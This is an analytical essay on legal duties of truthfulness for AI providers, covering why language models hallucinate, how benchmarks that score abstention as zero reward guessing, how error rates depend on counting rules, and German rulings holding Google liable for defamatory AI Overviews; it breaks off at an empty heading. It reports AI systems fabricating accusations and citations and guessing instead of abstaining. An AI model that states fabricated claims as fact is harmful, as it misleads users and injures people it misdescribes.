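# Legal duties of truthfulness for AI systems that are sometimes wrong

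## Why language models state falsehoods, and what a legal duty must settle

A legal duty of truthfulness for an AI system obliges its provider, the company that develops the system or offers it to users, to keep the system's statements true, or true to some set degree. A statute, a regulator or a contract could impose it. The laws of fraud, perjury and defamation have long imposed duties of this kind on people. It is less clear whether anything comparable already binds the providers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) searched existing law for such a duty and proposed a way to create one. The Royal Society's news release, *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*, describes what they found as limited and sector-specific.

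Language models sometimes produce plausible statements that are false or unsupported, known as hallucinations, and no provider has yet eliminated them from a general-purpose system. How much a law can fairly demand of providers depends on what causes these errors, because providers can do a great deal about some causes and very little about others.

### How a model produces a statement

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of text until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant, partly by using human ratings of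 its answers.

Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the company's research, compares the task to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will teach it to identify each pet's birthday. Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns, so errors in them fade as models grow, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model can still complete "she was born on" with a date, because such sentences usually continue that way, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one. In the research paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

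Kalai and colleagues argue that language models produce errors because they are fitted to text at all, not because they write one word at a time. Any assignment of probabilities to whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. To show where the errors come from, they turn generation into a yes-or-no question. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice its error rate when classifying statements this way. Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart therefore also makes the model produce false ones.

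A missing pattern is only one such cause. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, probably because tokens hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out and correctly answers "1". Models also repeat errors in their training text and make errors on questions unlike anything in it. A provider can fix the letter-counting with a better model, but even a better model cannot deduce a birthday that is absent from its training data.

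### A floor under the error rate of base models

Kalai and Vempala (2024) quantify that last kind of error in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They show that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods about facts of a given kind at a rate about equal to the fraction of those facts that appear only once in its training data.

Calibration ordinarily means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy: of answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. A base model states no confidence, so Kalai and Vempala use a related notion. Take all the pieces of information that the model generates with a given probability; in a calibrated model they turn up in real text, on average, with that same probability. Pretraining pushes models towards this, because a model that is off in this respect could improve its training score simply by rescaling its probabilities. In approximate form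 the bound is:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of training facts seen exactly once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration}$$

Suppose 1,000 training documents each give one person's birthday, and 200 of them, or 20%, give a birthday found in no other document. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share as the chance that the next document, drawn from the same source, would give a birthday missing from all 1,000. A calibrated model must then assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays absent from its training documents. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

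The full formula subtracts further corrections, which can be large. In the 2024 version, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, one correction is 300 times the ratio of truths to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which is more than the entire 20%. The original bound is therefore useful only where falsehoods outnumber truths far more heavily, as with who ate what, where and when. The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, and it reduces this correction to 2/364, about half a point. With a billion training examples, the correction for sampling error subtracts another half point. This leaves a lower bound of about 19%, minus any miscalibration in the model.

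Kalai and Vempala assume a tidy world:

- The facts are arbitrary, so that nobody could infer one from the others.
- Each document holds at most one of them, and the training text contains no falsehoods.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and no unseen fact stands out as likelier than the rest.
- The world does not change, and the model writes without a prompt.

Some of these simplifications make the result more striking, since errors in real training data should push the rate up. Others may make it look stronger than it is. Kalai and Vempala concede that the minimum could be lower when one document contains several facts. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that without the assumption that unseen facts are about equally probable, the bound no longer establishes a minimum above zero once the training corpus is large enough.

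The same paper distinguishes the conclusion that some hallucination must exist from the conclusion that it must occur at a particular rate, which people tend to confuse. The rate is more useful to a lawmaker, because the existence of errors does not justify any particular limit, while a rate that is near zero for capital cities and high for details from a single obituary suggests different limits for different subjects. The evidence broadly supports this pattern. Simulations by Miao and Kearns, summarised in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), found that hallucination varied with the novelty of the training set, as the theory predicts. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models fabricate more about a concept the rarer it is in their training data, and notes that medicine and law are full of rare terms.

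Hallucination is not inevitable in a product, because the bound applies to calibrated base models and a provider need not sell one. Kalai and colleagues give a deliberately trivial counterexample, a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it answers very few questions. Abstention (declining to answer or saying that one does not know) reduces errors but also lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. Looking facts up can also help. References to books and articles usually appear many times in training data, so the bound gives no reason for a model to invent them. Models have still invented them notoriously often, and Kalai and Vempala suspect causes such as limited model capacity, which a database of real titles would get around.

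A hypothetical provider sells hospitals a tool that summarizes a patient's record for the next doctor. The facts the tool needs are in the record. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate when it works from a given document, because a check against the source could filter out whatever the source does not support. Models do add unsupported details to summaries, even when instructed to keep to the text. But if the tool made up a diagnosis, the provider could hardly argue in court that the error was mathematically unavoidable.

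### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute the remaining hallucinations to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests score an answer as right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, because a guess might earn a point. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure, and it gets the higher score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

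Two of OpenAI's own models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

On a leaderboard that ranks by right answers, o4-mini wins by two points while making almost three times as many errors. (The more careful model still got 54% of the questions it did answer wrong, so even a simple error rate depends on what one divides by.)

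Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded when the search finds no clear answer. Human raters can add to this incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can reward fabrication. Guessing is also hard to stop with instructions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four leading models of 2025 that abstaining would earn three quarters of the credit for a right answer, and all four scored worse than a system that always abstained.

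The argument is convincing about the direction of the incentive, but it does not measure how much hallucination the incentive causes. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in a diagnosis that spreads responsibility over the whole field. But providers choose which scores to pursue, and OpenAI's release of a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA, with only slightly fewer right answers, is fairly good evidence that they are free to choose differently.

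### True, honest, accurate, calibrated

A statute that confused truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and calibration would be hard to enforce. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Data protection authorities favour the word accuracy, which usually means something narrower. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes it as agreement with a predetermined set of data that counts as correct. In testing, that means agreement with a reference answer, which is the source or expert judgement used to mark a statement. Calibration is a property of a body of answers rather than of any single answer.

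Suppose Mrs Smith is not allergic to penicillin, but a clerk has filed another patient's allergy note in her record. The hospital tool writes, with 95% confidence, that she is allergic to penicillin.

The statement is untrue, but it is accurate if the record is the reference answer. It is also honest if the system's internal state represents her as allergic. The tool may still be perfectly calibrated if 95% of the statements it makes at that confidence are right, because this one is among the other 5%. If the tool had instead skipped the note by mistake and written that she has no known allergies, the summary would be true by luck but inaccurate against the record.

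Evans and colleagues would base standards on truthfulness, although they regard honesty as worth encouraging. To test honesty, an examiner must establish what a system believes, and it is unclear whether present systems have beliefs in any useful sense. Also, if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, a system does best by coming to believe the falsehood. To test truthfulness, an examiner only has to compare the statement with the facts. But a system that states nothing is perfectly truthful, so a duty that ignores how many questions a system answers would encourage silence.

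### What an enforceable duty has to settle

Whatever its form, a duty that a court or regulator could apply must answer six questions.

1. Who owes it? The provider is the natural candidate, but Evans and colleagues also hold responsible those who instruct a system or feed it misleading information, which could include a hospital that loads misfiled pages.
2. Which statements does it cover? It might reach every claim (one checkable assertion inside a longer answer) or only claims about, say, medication. Fiction has to fall outside.
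3. What counts as an error? Someone must choose the reference answer, and a grader, human or machine, must mark claims against it. Mrs Smith's allergy is an error on one choice and not on another.
4. How much error does it allow? The answer may be none, or a fixed threshold, or whatever remains after reasonable care.
5. Who proves a breach, and with what evidence? A patient typically holds one summary. A regulator could demand thousands.
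6. What follows a breach? Compensation, a fine, a correction and withdrawal from the market are all possible, and Evans and colleagues would make sanctions rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood.

The fourth question concerns an old distinction in contract law. UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, sets it out in its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*. A party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. Under a duty of result, an invented allergy puts the hospital tool's provider in breach however thoroughly it tested the product. Under a duty of effort, the provider meets its duty if it runs the tests a reasonable provider would run, even if the invented allergy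 injures someone, and is in breach if it tests nothing, even if every summary happens to be right.

Where a contract does not make clear which duty it creates, the next article of the Principles, reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, gives four factors to weigh: how the contract expresses the obligation, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. The Kalai and Vempala bound is directly relevant to the degree of risk. When a chatbot answers questions about obscure people from memory, failure is a normal risk, which favours a duty of effort. When a system summarises a document supplied to it, the risk is smaller and the case for a duty of result is stronger. Under the fourth factor, however, the hospital's control over its own records favours a duty of effort, at least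 for errors that begin in the record.

Although language models work by probability, a contract can impose a duty of result on their providers, rather than only a duty of effort, because the promised result can be a rate. If the contract allows no more than one claim in a hundred to be false, a provider that exceeds that rate is in breach however careful it was, but a single false claim is not in itself a breach. Evans and colleagues propose a hybrid of the two duties that applies to individual statements. They would penalise "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Under that standard, a provider could defend itself by pointing to the limits of current technology, but not by showing that it had been diligent.

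## Deciding what counts as one false statement

A contract that allows one false claim in a hundred must also specify what counts as one claim, which source to check claims against, and whether a wrong dose counts for more than a wrong date. These choices can change the same product's measured error rate several hundredfold.

In an example with invented figures, the same hospital tool writes 1,000 summaries of 20 claims each, or 20,000 claims in all. Of these claims, 100 are false, spread over 80 summaries. Five of the false claims are severe, each in a different summary.

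| What the rule counts | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of all claims | 100 / 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Summaries with any false claim, out of all summaries | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Summaries with a severe false claim, out of all summaries | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Severe false claims, out of all claims | 5 / 20,000 | 0.025% |

The provider could advertise a rate of 0.025% and a hospital could complain of a rate of 8%, and both would be right. Two of the rates happen to be 0.5%, so the parties could agree on that number but mean different things by it.

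### Splitting an answer into claims

One sentence often makes several claims. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, an AI summary mentioned a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication because of worsening control. The record showed a higher dose, but the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one. A grader who treats the sentence as one claim marks all of it false, while a grader who splits it finds a true claim about the dose and a false one about the reason.

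Evans and colleagues would split statements into claims and judge each separately, in the context of the claims before it, because an earlier sentence can change what a later one means. They would also separate interpreting a statement from checking it, so that every grader checks the same list of claims. If a claim is ambiguous, they would weight each reading by how likely a listener is to adopt it. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest by volume, and most people presumably take it to mean tallest.

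Researchers now often use a language model to split answers into individual claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Even a faithful split can be finer or coarser, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the number of pieces changes the score. Suppose a second splitter cuts every true claim in the hospital summaries in two ("a 70-year-old woman" becomes an age and a sex) and leaves the false claims whole. The total number of claims rises from 20,000 to 39,900, and the error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, although the summaries are the same. The share of summaries with an error stays at 8%. A rule that counts claims therefore needs to specify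 the splitting method as well as the threshold.

### Choosing the total

Evans and colleagues list claims, words, questions answered and conversations as possible totals for calculating an error rate. No fixed formula converts one rate into another, because the relation depends on how the errors cluster. The hospital tool's 100 false claims could make up every claim in five summaries or appear one each in 100 summaries, so an error rate of 0.5% of claims could mean that anywhere from 0.5% to 10% of summaries contain a false claim.

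Published figures for legal research tools vary in the same way. Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database and then gives the documents it finds to a language model. Some vendors had advertised the results as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim in the first preregistered study of such products, with a plan fixed in advance. The researchers put more than 200 queries to three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of them.

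The hallucination rate there is a share of all queries, including those a tool failed to answer properly. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, such as refusals or statements without a source, to more than 60% of queries, so it gave complete answers to fewer than 40%. It hallucinated on at least 17% of all queries, which means more than two in five of its complete answers were hallucinations.

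LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) urges caution with these results because the researchers appear to have tested older versions of the products.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured errors both ways. They tested eight experimental systems, made by combining two search methods with four language models, on 317 questions that experts had validated. The questions concerned the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and a national civil code. A claim counted as a hallucination if the evidence contradicted it or simply failed to support it. Here are two of the systems on the GDPR questions:

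| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 search | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4 with E5 search | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |

The GPT-5 system is twice as reliable per claim, but it writes so much more that its answers are just as likely to contain an error. The worst system hallucinated in 48.3% of its GDPR answers. Das and colleagues found similar patterns on another 142 questions written by legal experts.

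A third way to measure the error rate is per citation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The earlier GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 hallucinated 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57%. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so the rise since 2024 would probably be steeper if hallucinated citations were counted per document.

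Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, uses an unusual definition of "hallucination rate". It divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, but its hallucination rate is more than half because the wrong answers are divided by only the 21% of questions it did not get right.

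Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4%, and a very small model called LFM3-1.7B is close behind at 8%. A model can do well on this measure while answering few questions correctly, as long as it abstains instead of guessing. A high net score is harder to get by abstaining, since a model that always abstains gets zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, even the best models scored just above zero. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

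A rule could also require consistency. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time, and that the best model scores 92.4%. This way of counting is demanding, because a model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each attempt would answer a question correctly ten times in a row only about 90% of the time.

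### Choosing the reference answer

Mrs Smith's misfiled allergy note was consistent with her record but factually wrong. Even when everyone agrees which source to check against, that source may be wrong. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in American states. Their reference answers came from a survey that takes government lawyers more than six months to compile. Answering yes every time would have matched the survey on 50% of the questions. Westlaw AI matched it on 58%, Lexis+ AI on 64%, and STARA, a research tool that some of the authors had helped to develop, on 83%.

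Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes and found that many were omissions by the lawyers. Correcting these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The two commercial tools had too many apparent errors to check in the same way, so the figures of 58% and 64% may be unfair to them, and comparing either with STARA's 92% certainly would be. A provider accused of exceeding a threshold would want the right to challenge the reference answers, and would have most reason to do so when the threshold is low. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions about popular misconceptions, then asked one outsider to pick the true reference answer for a random 100 and another to answer a random 250. The results suggested disagreement with 6% to 7% of the reference answers. They suspected that some of this came from the outsiders' own mistakes, but even so, nobody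 could use such a test to enforce a limit of 1%.

Sometimes the source neither confirms nor contradicts a claim. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) labels legal claims as supported, refuted or not found, and reports that models used as graders have more trouble spotting missing support than contradiction. If the hospital tool writes that a patient lives alone and the record does not mention it, the claim should count as an error even though it may well be true, because the tool's job is to report the record. The case for counting unsupported claims as errors is weaker for a general chatbot, since another source may support them.

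The definition of an error also has to cover the kinds of errors that harm people. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or had a different name, so they describe their figures as a lower bound. Their definition would not count a real case cited for something it never held. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include this kind of miscitation.

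Even the word "hallucination" is risky in a contract. Clinicians who reviewed the AI summaries of simulated records noted 11 errors but labelled only one, the diabetes example, as a hallucination. A clause that prohibited "hallucinations" might not cover the other ten.

### Grading severity

The hospital example has five severe errors only because its definition of "severe" is strict. Clinical researchers have used a broader two-tier rule from Asgari and colleagues, under which an error is major if it could affect a patient's diagnosis or management and minor otherwise. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that in their study, clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%, of which 44% were major. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* used the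 same rule at a 290-bed hospital in Japan and graded 10 of 19 hallucinations as major, including five of the six fabrications.

If 44% of the hospital tool's false claims were major, it would have 44 severe errors instead of five, and the rate would rise from 0.025% of claims to 0.22%. The count of five makes sense if "severe" means that a doctor who relied on the claim would probably cause serious injury. The two tests can produce quite different counts in practice. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 visits and found that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm.

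Evans and colleagues use "severe" in another sense. For them, a severe falsehood is one that any well-informed person would call obviously far from the truth. By that test, a summary that dates a patient's admission to 1826 contains a severe falsehood, although it will mislead nobody. A slightly wrong dose of a drug with a narrow safety margin is close to the truth and could kill. They suggest giving each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and weighting it as follows:

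$$\text{weight} = (1-\text{accuracy})^{a}$$

Two half-truths that score 0.5 weigh as much as one obvious falsehood when $a$ is 1, but it takes eight when $a$ is 3. A higher $a$ therefore stops an obvious falsehood from being lost among many small inaccuracies, but a medical regulator would need a separate weight for danger.

### Opinions, forecasts, fiction, old facts and omissions

On contested questions, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfidence rather than the position taken. Economists disagree about minimum wages, so a system would be at fault for flatly stating that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but not for taking that view while saying that many people read the evidence differently. The same approach works for medical records. If two consultants disagree in the record about whether a patient has lupus, it is an error to state that "the patient has lupus",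 but a grader can check the claim that "Dr Jones suspects lupus and Dr Patel doubts it".

A forecast needs to be judged on what was knowable when the system made it. "She should be able to go home on Friday" is an error if the patient's chart already showed a fever, but not if she developed the fever later, on Thursday night. For forecasts with a probability attached, Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators make their own estimate and compare it with the system's.

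Fiction is easy to exempt when a user asks for a story, but harder when a system presents it as fact. One TruthfulQA question asks what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. GPT-3 answered with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and Lin and colleagues marked the answer false because the question was about the real world. They also mark a claim false if it is true only within a belief system, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", but they count "No comment" as truthful.

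Whether a statement is false can depend on the date used to judge it. Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination that Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The same answer would have been right in 2021. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) would test whether an authority supports a claim in the relevant jurisdiction and court and on the relevant date. The natural date is usually the day of the answer, since that is when the user relies on it. A provider with older data can protect itself by stating the date of the data. For example, "taking warfarin as of 3 May" remains true after a doctor stops the drug on 4 May.

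Omissions are the hardest to fit into an error rate. A summary that makes 20 true claims but leaves out a penicillin allergy contains no false statement. Yet *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that leaving out safety-critical information may do as much harm as inventing it. Asgari and colleagues found omissions at a rate of 3.45%, more than twice the rate of hallucinations.

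Evans and colleagues deliberately leave omissions out of their basic standard, which almost never requires a system to volunteer information. They propose that users ask follow-up questions instead, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. A doctor reading a printed summary cannot do that. A rule can count omissions only if it lists what a summary must contain. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* does this for newborns in intensive care, checking each summary field by field against the full chart and classifying failures as omissions, unsupported assertions or contradictions. A drafter can write such a list for a discharge summary, but it is hard to imagine one for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

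### Negligent falsehoods

Under Evans and colleagues' "negligent falsehoods" standard, evaluators judge separately whether a statement was unacceptably likely to be false and whether AI systems of the time could have recognised this. To judge the first, they may use everything they know, including facts that emerged later. To judge the second, they consider only information that the system could easily have accessed or that its developer or owner should have supplied. When the hospital tool repeats the misfiled allergy note, the claim is false, but it is negligent only if current systems could have detected the misfiling, perhaps from another patient's name at the top of the page.

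The standard refers to likelihood because evaluators often don't know the truth. A true statement can therefore breach it. If the tool guesses a missing blood group, the claim was unacceptably likely to be false even if the guess turns out to be right. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could then reverse the penalty.

They have another reason to judge the statement and not the belief, besides the difficulty of establishing what a system believes. In a product made of many connected systems, the part that writes a sentence may have no access to what another part has stored, much as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something her colleagues know is false. The product as a whole could have avoided the falsehood, even though no part of it was dishonest.

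They reject harm as the test because proving it means tracing events well beyond the statement. That is expensive, and it misses people who never learn that they were deceived. Suppose a summary lists an allergy the patient doesn't have, so the doctor chooses a less effective antibiotic and the patient recovers two days late. Probably no one will connect the delay with the summary, but a grader with the record can identify the error in minutes. But a standard based on statements also counts harmless errors, so grading severity matters more.

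For the second part of the standard, Evans and colleagues suggest comparing the system with others built for similar purposes. Judging it against its own capabilities would reward companies for deploying weak systems. If an AI salesman claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only UVB, and almost all other sales systems would have described the hat more truthfully, the claim is negligent. This comparison fails when there are few comparable systems, or when all of them have the same incentive to exaggerate. The alternative is for evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems to both score each statement for accuracy, and to call it negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold.

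That alternative needs a number, and the comparison does not remove that need. It shows only that other systems would have done better, not that the chance of falsehood was unacceptable, and "almost all" is itself a rough quantity. Graders can manage without a number in clear cases, such as when the first page of a record says "penicillin allergy" in capitals and the summary says "no known allergies".

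Suppose a handwritten dose looks like 50 mg but has a one-in-ten chance of being 10 mg, and the tool writes "50 mg". Some graders would find a 10% risk intolerable for a dose and others would accept it, and the phrase "unacceptably likely" is too vague to settle the disagreement. Evans and colleagues expect the acceptable level to vary with the context and with the confidence a statement conveys, so "probably 50 mg, but the note is hard to read" might pass where "50 mg" would not. That helps a provider decide how to phrase a doubtful claim, but graders still do not know how much doubt is too much. Across 20,000 claims, the differences between graders could easily exceed the error rate they are supposed to measure.

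One way to set a number is to compare the harm of a false statement with the harm of an unnecessary silence. Demir asked ten models to choose the correct holding of a court case in 5,314 questions, after removing the correct holding from the options in 1,670 of them. The six conventional language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670. The most cautious model, Jev, did so in 30%, but it also declined to choose in 26% of the questions that did include the correct holding. Demir compares the two failures by counting a wrong citation as $k$ times as harmful as an unnecessary referral to a human.

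Under that scoring, if a claim has probability $p$ of being false, stating it costs $kp$ on average and withholding it costs $1-p$. A system should therefore state the claim only if

$$p < \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the two failures are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If a false statement is five times as bad, the limit is about 17%, and if it is ten times as bad, about 9%. The doubtful dose would be narrowly unacceptable under the 9% limit. Demir uses these values of $k$ only as illustrations and knows of no empirical estimate for legal research. If a rule does not set $k$, each grader will have to choose a value.

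## Liability for a single false statement

Someone injured by a false statement can sue over that statement alone, even if everything else the defendant said was true. Nobody then has to agree on a total number of statements, an error threshold or a way of splitting sentences into claims. Courts have handled defamation this way for centuries. The claimant identifies the words, one side has to prove the facts behind them, and the judge rules on those words.

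### The Munich ruling against Google

Verlagshaus24 is a Munich publisher's online shop. On 20 January 2026, a Google search for its name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, returned an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary links. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid being traced. In a search six days later, the overview also listed unexpected bills after telephone calls that customers could not remember. The AI had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that does not mention the publisher.

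The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February, a search still produced much the same answer. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court granted most of the injunction that the two companies wanted (LG München I 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

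German law allows people and companies to demand that an "interferer" stop violating their rights, even if the interferer was not at fault. It treats direct and indirect interferers differently. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. The court reasoned that an operator cannot check the whole web and that people could not sensibly use the internet without search.

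The Munich judges treated Google as a direct interferer because the overview summarised the results in its own words, under its own headings and with its own advice to readers. Above all, it made accusations that none of the linked pages had made. Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting anyone, and people can still find things on the web without overviews. The judges also noted that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue over these accusations.

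Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that speakers normally remain liable for a statement even if readers can disprove it. German press law protects people against a misleading front page, even if the article inside is accurate, because some readers see only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. A prominent warning might have weakened this part of the reasoning, though probably not the rest.

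The court did not need to find out whether each accusation was false. If a factual accusation could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that it was probably true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. If it was less damaging, the publishers had to show that it was false. The accusation that they worked with a particular debt collection firm might be just as false as the others, but they lost on it because the court did not consider it damaging enough and their sworn statement did not address it.

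They also lost over the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts, because the court held that neither overview contained it. The first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with almost exactly those words, although grammatically they describe "a known scam". A court and a careful reader can disagree about what a text states, even when the text is short.

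### What the injunction does

The injunction bars Google from repeating eight statements about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or, for Google's managers, up to six months' detention. The judgment awarded no damages, so Google pays only its share of the legal costs unless it repeats the statements.

By the time of the hearing, the overviews had changed, and one now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that this meant there was no risk of repetition. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again.

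That is a hard promise for the provider of a language model to keep. Suppose a corrected system repeats a barred statement in only one search out of 10,000. Over 20,000 independent searches, the chance of at least one repetition is:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

A provider could instead filter its answers or stop showing overviews for that company's name. The injunction doesn't require fault, but German courts impose these fines only for culpable breaches, so a provider with a good filter might avoid a fine if the statement reappears in a freak case.

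### The appeal and the other German cases

Google said on 12 June that it would appeal and that the case concerned specific and narrow errors, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). An appeal against an interim injunction can go no further than the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice will probably first consider the issue in another case. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* points to a ruling by the higher regional court in Hamm, which found a similar responsibility under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

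*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an injunction that the Aachen Regional Court issued on 24 September 2026. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in longer texts, had wrongly attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained twice, and Google refused to act. The Aachen judges followed the Munich court but also relied on Google's knowledge of the error. They thought Google would have discovered it by simply putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That is a weak test, because a chatbot may also give in to an objection that is wrong.

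In LG Berlin II (2026), decided four days after the Munich ruling, a perfume company tried to stop AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. It lost because Google had not itself used the trademarks. The court found that Google neither steers the content of the summaries nor presents them as its own commercial communication. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) says this view of what a search engine does differs markedly from the one in the Munich ruling.

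The two rulings conflict only in part, because a company is liable under trademark law only if it uses the mark in its own advertising or other commercial communication, and defamation law has no such requirement. But the courts disagree about who controls the text. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms.

All these cases still require proof that the statement was false. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false.

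### Fault, warnings and harm in Georgia and Hangzhou

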